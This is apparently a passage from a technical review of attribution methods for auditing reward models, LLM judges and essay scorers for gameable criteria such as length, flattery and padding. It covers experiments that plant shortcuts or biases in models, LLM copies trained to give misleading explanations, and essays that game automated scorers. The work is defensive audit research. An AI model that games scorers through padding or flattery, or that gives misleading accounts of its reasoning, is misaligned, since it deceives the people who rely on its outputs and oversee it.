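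Complete and linear attribution methods can do no better than guessing on two questions that matter for audits. The first, recourse, is whether a person should increase or decrease a feature to get a better result. The second concerns spurious features, and is whether the output stays the same or changes by at least some amount $\varepsilon$ when a feature varies. A positive attribution to length therefore does not imply that more words raise the score, and an attribution of zero does not imply that length has no effect.

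A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate an average over a simple family of models, $f(x) = ax^m - x$, with $m$ at least 2 and $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x=1$, for suitable baselines, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in more than a quarter of the draws. With $m=2$ and $a=1$, the slope is +1, but a baseline with a mean of zero and a mean square of 0.6 gives an attribution of −0.6. They also trained networks on eight datasets of tables and images, but no text, and SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments.

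### How much smoothness is enough

The theorem doesn't apply to linear scorers because they violate its third assumption. The attribution and the distance from the baseline determine a linear scorer's weight, so any two linear scorers that share both values must behave the same way near the input.

Plain gradients and the usual form of LIME are exempt for another reason, which is that they are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can answer the sensitivity question perfectly from the gradient if the change is small enough. But how small depends on the scorer, and a response can't change by less than a word. Suppose a scorer gives a response of $n$ words a score of $f(n) = 0.004n + 0.01\sin n$, which is 0.004 points a word plus a small ripple. Adding 100 words always raises the score by between 0.38 and 0.42 points. But the slope at a given length can be anything from −0.006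 to +0.014, so at some lengths the gradient has the wrong sign.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this example. It starts with the set of functions that the auditor considers possible and that give the observed score at the input. An explanation is informative if it narrows this set to a less complex one, using a standard measure of complexity, how well the set can fit random labels. For linear functions, the score and the gradient together leave only one candidate. For linear functions with small ripples, the gradient rules out some candidates but leaves the set as complex as before, because a function can change its slope at one point and keep almost the same values elsewhere. Gradients are also uninformative about differentiable functions in general, and SHAP values are uninformative about decision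 trees in general.

They also show that gradients become informative when the auditor knows that the function's slopes and curvature are small, and that SHAP values become informative when she knows that the tree is shallow. A developer could help by disclosing such a property, or by certifying that an explanation holds for a whole region around the input.

Real scorers may well be smoother than the functions in these proofs, but the auditor needs evidence about the scorer she is auditing. Limiting steepness does not by itself make complete and linear methods reliable, since Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem still holds when no function in the class can change faster than a fixed rate. For example, the length scorer never changes by more than 0.014 points per word, yet its attribution still has the wrong sign.

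### Words inside a transformer

Most current reward models and LLM judges are transformers, whose architecture makes a word's effect on the score depend on the other words. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that a transformer cannot score a text by giving each token (a word or part of a word) a fixed number of points and adding them up. Each layer computes a weighted average of vectors that represent the tokens, so if the input is one token repeated, the average is the same however many copies there are. An additive scorer would add the token's points again for each copy.

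They propose a simple model that behaves in this way. Each token $t_i$ has a value $v_i$, which is its effect on its own, and an importance $s_i$, which determines how far it outweighs its neighbours:

$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose "excellent" has a value of 2, "the" has a value of 0, and they are equally important, so the score is the average of the words' values. "Excellent" alone scores 2, and repeating it leaves the score at 2. "Excellent the" scores 1, and another "excellent" raises that to 1.33. The same word can add 2 points, nothing or a third of a point depending on the words around it, and a method that gives each word a single number can't represent this. When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random words from reviews, their model, which gives each word a value and an importance, predicted the classifiers' outputs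 with up to 70% less error than the next best method.

The proof leaves out positional embeddings, the signals that tell a transformer where each token is. With them, a transformer can in principle distinguish ten copies of a word from twenty. Leemann and colleagues argue that networks of reasonable size still can't learn to add. When they trained transformers with positional embeddings on additive data, the scores stayed almost constant as a word was repeated. A reward model can still favour long responses, but an auditor shouldn't expect that preference to appear as a fixed number of points for each word.

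### Deleted words and neutral baselines

In tabular data, an auditor can replace one applicant's income with another's and still have a plausible applicant. LIME and Shapley value methods also alter text, usually by deleting words, but the result is often not plausible text. For example, deleting "question" from a response that opens with "What a wonderful question" leaves "What a wonderful". The score may then fall because the sentence is broken, but the attribution will count the drop as the word's contribution.

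The problem grows with the number of deletions. When a Shapley method adds 300 words in random order, each word is equally likely to be added to any number of others from 0 to 299, so in nine cases out of ten more than 30 words are missing. Most of the attribution therefore comes from scoring garbled text, of a kind that may never have appeared in the scorer's training data. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that zeroing a word's internal representation, a common alternative to deleting it, can also produce inputs unlike any natural text.

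*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this concern in its definition of a faithful attribution. The attributions must predict the effects of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and the model must have been trained to handle that kind of intervention. Gradient methods fail the first condition because a local slope describes only very small changes, and people make larger ones. Deletion methods fail the second because they use a baseline unlike the model's training data. Masking words meets the second condition if training included masked text, so a developer who plans to audit a scorer by deletion could add such text to its training, but an auditor who receives a finished scorer usually can't.

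Text also lacks a neutral baseline. Merrick and Taly mention the empty string as a typical choice for classifying sentiment. An empty film review plausibly expresses no opinion, but an empty answer to a question is a very bad answer. If a reward model scores the empty answer −6 and the actual response 2, the attributions must sum to 8 points, most of which may come just from answering the question. A dozen words of flattery that add half a point are then hard to notice.

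Another response to the same prompt is often a better baseline for a reward model. Training gives meaning only to differences between scores, and with this baseline the auditor compares two texts that someone might actually write. But the words of two responses rarely line up, so the auditor still has to decide which word in one replaces which word in the other.

### What the attribution explains

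A reward model returns one number, so an auditor knows which output to explain. With language models that generate text, the first difficulty that Sarpong and Commey list is choosing the output, which could be the probability of a single token, of the whole sequence, or of a correct answer. The auditor also has to choose whether to use tokens, sentences or whole documents as features. For the largest models, Sarpong and Commey consider the repeated passes that integrated gradients needs too computationally demanding to be practical.

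These choices matter for an LLM judge that writes out its reasons before giving a verdict. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model translating into French that has written "Le chien est" and is about to add "noir". If the attribution covers all the preceding text, the French words get credit for helping to predict "noir". If it covers only the prompt, the credit goes mostly to "black". Both attributions are legitimate, but they answer different questions. Similarly, an attribution over all the text before a judge's verdict could credit the judge's own sentence "Response A is more thorough", when the auditor wants to know what in response A led the judge to write that sentence.

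*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through the intermediate text, using a graph that links the prompt, the generated reasoning and the answer. On 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, the graphs did better than direct attribution in all 40 comparisons on two datasets, by 11% on average. The tests measured how outputs changed when the researchers perturbed the input, so they also have the problem that perturbed text can be unnatural.

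### Disagreement between methods

The methods can't all be right about a neural scorer, and tests so far haven't shown which one is best. In a deletion test on film reviews, where lower numbers are better, Leemann and colleagues report averages of 0.03 for SHAP, 0.09 for LIME, 0.50 for integrated gradients and 0.54 for plain gradients. LIME did about as well as SHAP on BERT, one of the three models tested, but much worse on GPT-2.

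Huang and Chan compared eight attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two fairly small open models, with tasks such as judging film reviews and answering yes-or-no questions. In an earlier version of the test, each method's scores determined how many words were kept, so a method could do well by keeping more text. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words and integrated gradients about 18. Huang and Chan corrected this by making every method keep the same expected share of words. They then measured whether the output stayed the same when the model saw mainly the highly rated words, and whether it changed when those words were removed.

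No method was clearly best at the first task, and integrated gradients did about as well as the others. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the top words were wrongly ranked or the models needed more context. On the second task, for each model, at least two methods did worse on average than random scores. In one example, a negative review contained the phrase "very little positive", and several methods picked out "positive" or a word near it but missed the phrase that reversed its meaning.

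Part of the disagreement comes from biases in the methods themselves. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested six methods on classifiers of artificial sequences of only commas and full stops. These sequences have no meaning that could justify a preference for one mark or position, so they expose a method's own biases. The methods differed in which positions and which punctuation mark they tended to rank first. If the opening words of a response always get the most credit, an auditor should therefore check whether the method would do the same with any text.

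Several attribution methods can agree on a feature and still mislead. In the length example, all complete methods agreed on +3, which would have misled the student. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They trained two classifiers to recognise the sentiment of film reviews from directions in the model's internal state. For the linear classifier, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input necessarily agreed. For a small neural classifier, the three methods' rankings had correlations between 0.42 and 0.80.

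They then changed each direction and measured how far the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" moved. For the neural classifier, SHAP's ranking had a correlation of only 0.28 with the size of these effects and no reliable correlation with their sign. The linear classifier's attributions did no better, even though they were exact for that classifier. This suggests that part of the mismatch comes from differences between the classifiers and the language model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the error of the attribution methods.

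Another test by Xie and Al-Moubayed is more encouraging for audits of padding and flattery. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, the attributions distinguished the directions that had changed from others 79% of the time, where chance is 50%. When they deleted a sentiment word instead, the figure was 52%. People who game a scorer usually add something, and the methods handled additions better than deletions.

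### From attributions to direct queries

The impossibility theorem rules out a guarantee that attributions are correct, but a particular attribution may still be right. An auditor can therefore use attributions to decide what to test, without relying on them as evidence. If "wonderful" ranks high in many responses, she can test whether the reward model favours flattery, and if it doesn't, she has lost only the time the test took. But she won't test features with low attributions, so a criterion that the method misses stays hidden, as length would with the 225-word baseline.

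Attributions can also be useful without being exact. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) trained a method that uses attention weights, which record how strongly a language model draws on each earlier token, to predict the effects of removing parts of a text. It matched methods that carry out many removals, with much less computation, and dropping the parts of the context that it rated least important improved the model's answers to questions. These results support using it to find text that matters. The method still learns from removals, though, so it can't be more reliable than they are when a removal leaves text that nobody would write.

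Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model. For the 400-word essay, the question might be whether adding up to 100 words can change the score by at least 0.2 points. If the auditor knows that each added word changes the score by at most 0.02 points, she can score versions with 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 extra words. Every length is within five words of one she has scored, so a change of 0.2 points at any length would appear as a change of at least 0.1 in one of her versions. These ten queries answer the question, which no complete and linear attribution is guaranteed to do.

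The number of queries needed rises steeply when features have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a watermark of ten pixels and a model whose output can't change faster than its input. Detecting a 1% change in output from a 5% change in the pixels, with more than 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, takes about 20,000 queries. The query count grows exponentially with the number of features, so an auditor can't check every combination of words this way. She needs a short list of candidates, and attribution is one way to get it.

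With text, she also has to specify whether the extra words are repetition, a new argument or something else, because the scorer may respond differently to each.

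## Experiments with a shortcut planted in the model

An auditor who uses attribution to decide what to test needs to know how often the method would miss a criterion that the scorer uses. She can't measure this on a finished scorer, because nobody knows all of its criteria. To know the right answer in advance, researchers have to plant a criterion themselves. They train a model so that it must rely on a certain cue, such as a watermark on an image or a particular word in a text, and then check whether the attributions point to the cue.

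Other tests have no known right answer to check attributions against, so they rely on imperfect substitutes. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) points out that comparing attributions with human judgement favours explanations that look sensible, although a model may use something that no person would. Deletion tests can fail when either of two features is enough to produce the same score. If a text contains both "excellent" and "superb", and either word is enough for top marks, deleting the higher-ranked word leaves the score unchanged, and the test counts a correct attribution as an error.

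### Making the model depend on the cue

Adding a cue to the training data doesn't guarantee that the model will rely on it alone. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network was 97% accurate on backgrounds with no animal in them, so it had learned the association. But when Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same kind of data, it was highly accurate on the backgrounds alone and on the animals alone. An attribution that credits the bird may therefore be correct, even though the 2020 study would count it as an error.

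Zhou and colleagues remove this ambiguity by changing the labels. Each training example keeps its original label with probability $r$ and gets the opposite label otherwise. A model that ignores the planted cue then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r=0.5$, the original content does not help predict the new label. The researchers then add the cue to the examples with one of the new labels, so a model can beat the limit only by using the cue. Even on a small test set, luck is an unlikely explanation for a high score, since the chance of guessing at least 19 out of 20 labels correctly is about one in 50,000.

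With a higher $r$, the original content keeps some of its value and shares the credit with the cue. Suppose $r=0.8$ and the model is always right. It would be right half the time with no information, at most 80% of the time with only the original content, and always with only the cue. The cue therefore adds 50 percentage points of accuracy when it is added first and at least 20 when it is added second, for an average of at least 35. The total gain is 50 points, so the cue's Shapley value is at least 70% of the total. In general, its share is at least $1.5-r$.

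A model can also use the absence of a cue. If only the positive images have a watermark, an empty corner is evidence for the negative class, so a correct attribution should credit that corner in both classes. The same difficulty arises in text, because a reward model that favours compliments will score a plain answer lower even though no word in that answer accounts for the lower score.

### Results when the tester knows the cue

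Adebayo and colleagues (2020) tested fifteen attribution methods on the bird and dog images. They compared each attribution map with a mask covering only the background, on a scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to zero. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two variants of the gradient method scored below 0.08. A second comparison weighted the mask by the method's attribution for the same background without an animal, so a method could score well by being consistent between the two images. All fifteen methods scored at least 0.78 on this comparison, and one of the two gradient variants scored 0.98. Most of the methods did mark the background, but the second set of scores overstates how well they did so.

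Zhou and colleagues used a stricter design and found weaker results. They trained 100 networks to separate pairs of similar bird species, with random labels and one of five cues: blur, brightness, hue, pixel noise or a watermark. Seventy of the networks passed 95% accuracy, so nearly all of their attribution should have fallen in the altered region. None of the five attribution methods consistently placed it there. SHAP came closest, with an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map.

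SHAP also did best on watermarks, especially large ones. This is of limited use to an auditor, who can see a large watermark without help. For most other combinations of method and cue, attribution to the cue hardly rose during training, even as the networks' growing accuracy showed that they relied on it more.

Zhou and colleagues ran their text experiment on beer reviews with random labels. They changed every article in the positive reviews to "the" and every article in the negative ones to "a", so that only the articles predicted the label. A small recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, learned the rule and passed 97% accuracy. They then looked at its attention weights, which many people read as attributions. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, so someone reading the weights would have had almost no hint that the network depended on the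 articles.

The result also varied from one training run to the next. In another version, only the articles in the first half of each review carried the label. The first network put nearly all of its attention on those articles, so a tester who had stopped there would have concluded that attention was reliable. Across eleven runs, however, the average share was 15.9%, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points.

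Zhou and colleagues had more success with networks that first select a few words and then classify the text from those words alone. Most of these networks selected the articles almost perfectly. But when only some articles carried the label, the networks sometimes also selected ones that didn't. The selection step also has to be part of the model from the beginning, so this approach can't explain a scorer that someone else has already trained.

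Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested the more common attribution methods on text. They planted three kinds of shortcut, using invented words that didn't occur in the data. In the simplest, one word determined the label. In the second, a word determined the label only if another invented word was also present. In the third, the label depended on the order of two words. They measured precision, the share of the top-ranked words that belonged to the shortcut, using the top word for the simplest shortcut and the top two for the others. The table gives the results for film reviews, on an older recurrent network (LSTM) and on BERT, an early transformer.

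| Method | LSTM: one word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: word order | BERT: one word | BERT: word in context | BERT: word order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient magnitude | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

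All four methods found the single word in the LSTM, but none reliably found the two-word shortcuts. Gradient magnitude was clearly the best method for BERT but among the worst for the LSTM's two-word shortcuts. Small choices within a method mattered as much as which method was used. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient instead of taking its magnitude reduced the single-word precision from 0.99 to 0.41. The figures for integrated gradients on BERT use a mask symbol as the baseline, and switching to a padding symbol reduced the single-word precision from 0.99 to 0.28.

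These figures probably overstate how well the methods work, because an invented word that always determines the label is an unusually strong and compact cue. Bastings and colleagues chose word-level shortcuts partly because highlighting words can reveal them. They doubt that a reader could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlights.

### Cues that nobody suspects

The experiments so far measure whether the attribution falls on a cue that the tester planted, but an auditor usually doesn't know what the cue is. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) designed an experiment around this difference in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on a cue, they added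 the cue to images that the network had placed in other classes. They called the network spurious if more than 85% of these images moved to the class associated with the cue. They called a network normal only if less than 10% moved for every cue.

They then compared attribution maps in three situations. In the first, the auditor suspects the tag and can look at images that contain it. In the second, the auditor doesn't suspect the tag and may see only images without it. In the third, the network is normal, and the auditor may get a false alarm because the map highlights the tag even though the network ignores it. The next table gives the similarity between each map and a mask covering only the tag. In each cell, the first number is for the network that relies on the tag and the second is for the normal network.

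| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (averaged gradients) | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The normal network's maps often resemble the tag nearly as closely as the spurious network's maps do, and for plain gradients on dogs they resemble it more closely. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it, even though the spurious network's scores alone would suggest that the methods work. Adebayo and colleagues report these similarities instead of a false alarm rate, the share of normal networks that an auditor would wrongly reject.

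On images without the tag, the researchers compared the spurious network's maps with the normal network's. Guided backpropagation's maps had similarities of 0.64 to 0.75, so they gave little sign that anything was wrong. The other three methods had similarities of 0.32 to 0.42, which is fairly weak by the study's rule of thumb. But an auditor seldom has a normal network for comparison, and a difference between the maps doesn't identify a tag that isn't in the image. All of the methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the tester knew about the cue.

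Discovering an unknown cue is harder than confirming a suspected one for three reasons. First, the auditor has to see an input that contains the cue, since a local attribution can credit a flattering phrase only where the phrase occurs. If it occurs in 1% of responses, a random sample of 50 has a 60% chance of containing none. Second, even when a response contains the phrase, she has to pick it out from the other highlighted words, some of which may be false alarms. Third, highlighted words may never suggest a cue such as length or a confident tone, which has no particular place in the text. An auditor who already suspects flattery avoids the first two problems by choosing flattering responses and looking only at the flattery.

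### How people read attributions

An attribution map can be correct without changing anyone's mind. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs, the model's predictions and attribution maps from one of three methods, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

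With gradients and with SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for a model that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the second model's maps didn't highlight what they had expected, but some still recommended that model.

The participants rated a model trained on wrong labels much lower, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, mostly because of its predictions. Judging a model by its predictions is little help against shortcuts, because a model that uses one can be right on ordinary inputs. It may help even less with scorers, because a wrong score is harder to spot than a wrong dog breed. Few people could tell that an essay marked 4.3 deserved 4.0. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely less on predictions in tasks where they have no expertise.

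The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a warning helps. Its 200 participants rated dog classifiers on the same scale, but only some learned in advance which kinds of false cue might be present. Without the warning, the median rating of a spurious model was 4 for people who saw only predictions and 3 for people who also saw SmoothGrad maps. The maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. The medians were the same with the warning. Only one group rejected the spurious model, with a median of 2. These participants had received the warning and, instead of maps, saw scores for how much the model depended on named concepts such as "tag". So even people who knew what to look for did better with scores for named concepts than with a map they had to interpret.

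### Tests on newer language models

All of these experiments used image classifiers or text models much smaller than a current reward model. More recent experiments use language models with billions of parameters. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted rules in 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. Each copy answers yes or no to a description with ten named fields, such as a car's brand, colour and horsepower, and its hidden rule uses one to four of these fields. An LLM is given ten descriptions with the copy's answers, and sometimes the output of one interpretability method. It writes down its guess at the rule, and a second LLM uses this guess to predict the copy's answers to other descriptions.

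With the ten examples alone, the predictions were 75.0% accurate for copies not trained to explain themselves. Adding gradients raised this to 77.9%, and a refinement called relevance patching raised it to 79.7%. Methods that read the model's internal features or traced its circuits gave no reliable improvement. The advantage of gradients was larger when Zhong and colleagues scored only whether the LLM had named the right fields, penalising both missed fields and wrong ones. Relevance patching then scored 78.4%, compared with 61.6% for the examples alone. For rules with four fields, these scores were 56.7% and 34.0%, although the predictions were only 60.8% and 57.2% accurate. An auditor looking for gameable criteria mainly needs the names of the fields, so prediction accuracy understates how useful gradients are for auditing.

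Zhong and colleagues also trained some copies to explain their answers truthfully and others to cite fields unrelated to their rule. Asking for an explanation gave 81.8% accuracy with the truthful copies, better than any of the attribution methods. With the misleading copies, it gave 73.1%, slightly worse than using the examples alone, while relevance patching still gave 78.7%. Attribution is therefore most useful when the model's own explanation is missing or wrong. An auditor usually can't tell in advance whether an LLM judge's written reasons are truthful.

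The task lies between confirming a known cue and discovering an unknown one. The LLM has to pick out the fields that matter from a list of ten that includes all of them, whereas an auditor of a reward model has no such list. Zhong and colleagues describe their setting as simplified and favourable, so the modest gains are less encouraging for harder audits.

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested LIME and Kernel SHAP on five models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. These models read a text and return a probability for each permitted answer without writing anything, so they resemble an LLM judge that only picks a winner. The test suite has 86 planted rules, some of which apply when either of two triggers is present. Kernel SHAP recovered 57.1% to 82.1% of these either-or rules with probabilities and 89.3% to 100% with log-odds.

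The scale matters because a probability can't exceed 1. If one trigger already raises it to 0.99, the second can add at most 0.01, however strongly the model responds to it. Log-odds have no upper limit, so the second trigger's effect can still be measured. Reward models usually return unbounded scores, but the same problem could affect judges that return a probability or a grade from 1 to 5. Delaunay's results come from a single-author preprint and concern rules that the tester already knew.

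To test whether an auditor can find unknown cues, it must not be told what was planted. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes such a test. The auditor is an LLM that can only query the models and see their predictions. The researchers plant three kinds of flaw in models trained on real patient data, and they set the rules for judging the auditor's reports before the first run. Models trained on real data also have irregularities that nobody planted, so an auditor that reported every oddity would be useless even though it would find all the planted flaws.

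### Attribution size and changed decisions

An accurate attribution can still be the wrong quantity for an audit. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tried to find the applicants whose outcome depended on sex, race or age. Barach trained the scorer, a logistic regression with no planted shortcut, on census records, using an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for a successful application. A decision counted as changed if switching the protected features to the advantaged group's values gave a different outcome.

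One way to search for these decisions is to calculate the share of each applicant's total attribution, ignoring signs, that comes from the protected features. Given one changed and one unchanged decision, this share ranked the changed one higher only 26.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Barach explains that the share ignores how close the applicant was to the threshold. The same problem arises in essay scoring. Suppose that the pass mark is 3.0, and that padding contributed 1.0 points to an essay that scored 4.6 and 0.2 points to one that scored 3.1. Padding accounts for a larger share of the first essay's score, but only the second essay would have failed without it.

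Barach proposes a rival method that resets the protected features, scores the applicant again and ranks decisions by the change in score. It ranked a changed decision above an unchanged one 96.3% of the time, but it had a large advantage because Barach used the same resetting to define which decisions had changed. On a second dataset with only one protected feature, its ranking was perfect, which Barach says was to be expected. Ranking applicants by their closeness to the threshold achieved 88.3% without any information about the protected features.

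The experiment therefore shows that a feature's share of the attribution is a poor guide to which decisions it changed, but not that the rival method would do better against an independent standard. In one of Barach's own explanations, resetting the protected features raised a rejected applicant's score by 38.2 points, from 28.1 to 66.3, but the contributions listed for those features add up to only 21.5 points. The contributions come from a separate linear model fitted to the scorer's outputs, and that model doesn't reproduce the full change.

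### A dry run on a copy of the scorer

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before any real audit, in which developers train models that are guaranteed to use certain known features and check that the planned method highlights them. This check matters because a method that works on one architecture or one kind of cue may fail on another. Researchers have also injected biases into reward scores to test automated searches, and poisoned reward models to test the analysis of internal features.

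For a reward model, a dry run could combine the random labels of Zhou and colleagues with the mixed training data of Bastings and colleagues:

1. Choose a cue like the ones that the audit is meant to find, such as an opening compliment in varied wording.
2. Take a sample of the training comparisons, pick the preferred response in each pair at random, and add a compliment to it.
3. Train a copy of the scorer on the original comparisons together with these new ones.
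4. Confirm that the copy prefers the complimented response in fresh pairs made in the same way.
5. Give the copy to an auditor who doesn't know the cue, and record whether the attribution method leads her to it.
6. Repeat the exercise with control copies, in which compliments are equally common in preferred and rejected responses, and count the false alarms.

Mixing the data keeps the copy close to the original. Bastings and colleagues enlarged their datasets by 20%, and accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of at most 0.6 points. The fresh pairs in step 4 are also worth running on the original scorer. The compliments in those pairs are unrelated to quality, so if the original prefers the response with the compliment much more than half the time, the auditor has found a gameable criterion without using attribution.

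The control copies matter because a method that highlights compliments in every model would pass the first five steps. A few controls don't prove much, since even if the auditor raises no false alarms on 20 of them, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Training that many copies of a large reward model is expensive. A developer might use smaller versions, but the method may behave differently on the full-sized scorer. An outside auditor who can only query the scorer can't make a true copy.

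A planted compliment that always marks the preferred response is easier to find than a preference that a scorer learned from slightly biased labellers. The developer can weaken the cue by adding the compliment to the preferred response in 70% of the new pairs and to the rejected response in the rest, then lower that percentage until the method no longer finds the cue. Below that level, a low attribution on the original scorer is not evidence that the scorer ignores compliments.

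## Attribution applied to essay scorers, judges and preference votes

In the experiments with planted shortcuts, researchers knew which shortcuts attribution should find. An auditor of a real scorer has only its scores and, if the developer allows it, access to the scorer itself. Researchers have nevertheless applied attribution to trained essay scorers, LLM judges and reward models, and to the human votes that reward models learn from.

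### How writers gamed early essay scorers

Writers found gameable criteria in essay scorers long before anyone applied attribution methods to those scorers. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (Parekh, Singla and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest from the early 2000s in which Powers and colleagues asked 27 people to write essays that e-rater would score very inaccurately. The winning entry repeated one paragraph 37 times. Powers and colleagues concluded that repetition and words taken from the essay question made e-rater's scores unreliable.

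In 2014, Les Perelman and colleagues released BABEL, a program that turns a few keywords into a nonsense essay, with phrases such as "torpor of library". ETS's scorer gave these essays high marks, and Perelman's group concluded that the scorer had learned to reward obscure vocabulary. The marks show that an essay can score well without making sense, but not which property earned the points, because BABEL essays have flawless spelling as well as rare words. In another paper, Perelman argued that length was the main predictor of essay marks.

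Not every trick worked. ETS's own researchers tested "shell" language, stock phrases that structure an argument without adding content, and concluded that the GRE scorer could handle it. All of these tests treat the scorer as a closed box, so they can show that a trick works, but any explanation of why it works is a guess.

### Word-level attribution in neural essay scorers

Parekh and colleagues tried to replace the guesses with attributions by applying integrated gradients to two neural scorers, neither of which is a transformer. One, SkipFlow, was designed to capture an essay's coherence. The other is a memory network, which compares a new essay with stored examples of each grade. Both were trained on a public collection of about 13,000 school essays on eight prompts. Their scores agree well with those of human markers, at 0.76 and 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is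 the agreement expected by chance.

SkipFlow's attributions fell almost entirely on the first 30% of the essay. The memory network's attributions covered the whole text, but the strongest often went to words such as "is", "was" and "about" rather than words related to the topic.

To check these results, the researchers deleted the 20% of words with the lowest attributions. This lowered the scores of 18% of essays under SkipFlow and 32% under the memory network on a prompt that asks for a story about patience, marked out of 30. The average loss was about 0.3 points. When an earlier study by some of the same researchers deleted a similar share of words at random, the memory network's scores fell by about 20%. So the attributions, unlike random selection, had picked out words that had little effect on the score.

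They also rebuilt essays from nothing, adding the words with the highest attributions first. In one case the top 40% of the words, which form no readable sentence, scored 21 with SkipFlow and 18 with the memory network. The complete essay had scored 20 and 18. Parekh and colleagues call this "word-soup" scoring, since a few ingredients determine the result and their order hardly matters. Three further changes to the essays support the description:

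| Change to the essay | Score difference, SkipFlow | Score difference, memory network |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in random order | 10% | 2% |
| Words in random order | about 7% | about 1% |
| Top and bottom 10% of words replaced with similar words | 4.8% | 2.4% |

The two shuffling tests are the strongest evidence in the study, and they don't rely on integrated gradients. If a scorer gives an essay almost the same mark after its words are shuffled, it isn't measuring organisation. The results may not hold for newer scorers, because transformers have more ways to use word order.

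The memory network's results are less striking given its score for an empty essay. Removing every word lowered SkipFlow's scores by about 18 points out of 30 but the memory network's by only about 6, so an essay the memory network scored at 18 would keep about 12 points with no words in it. This makes it easier for a word-soup to come close to the original score. It also conflicts with Parekh and colleagues' baseline assumption that an empty essay scores zero, under which the attributions add up to the whole score. For this essay, they could add up to only about 6.

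The study's title comes from a test with false statements. The researchers inserted claims such as "the world is flat" into 100 essays for each prompt and found that the claims had positive attributions in both scorers. In the printed example, SkipFlow's score rose from 24 to 25 and the memory network's stayed at 18. When the false claim opened the essay, about 70% of its words ranked among the top 20% of all words by attribution. When it came last, about 30% did. The test shows that the scorers don't penalise falsehood, but it doesn't show that they score false statements higher than true ones, because a true sentence in the same place might have had the same effect.

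Parekh and colleagues also scored 15 BABEL essays. The memory network's attributions were negative for rare words such as "legerdemain" and "propinquity" and positive for common ones such as "celebration", the reverse of what Perelman's group had concluded about ETS's scorer. Both conclusions could be right, since the scorers are different. But the impossibility theorem shows that the sign of an attribution is weak evidence about a neural scorer. A better test would be to replace "propinquity" with "nearness" and score the essay again.

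### Surrogate models

Word-level attribution is a poor way to find criteria such as length or cohesion, which belong to the whole essay. A surrogate model is a simple model that an auditor fits to reproduce a scorer's outputs and then interprets in its place. The procedure has five steps:

1. Measure a set of named properties in a large number of essays.
2. Collect the scorer's score for each essay. Human marks play no part.
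3. Fit a model that predicts these scores from the properties, using only some of the essays.
4. Predict the scores of the remaining essays and compare the predictions with the real scores.
5. If the match is close enough, attribute the surrogate's predictions to the properties and rank them.

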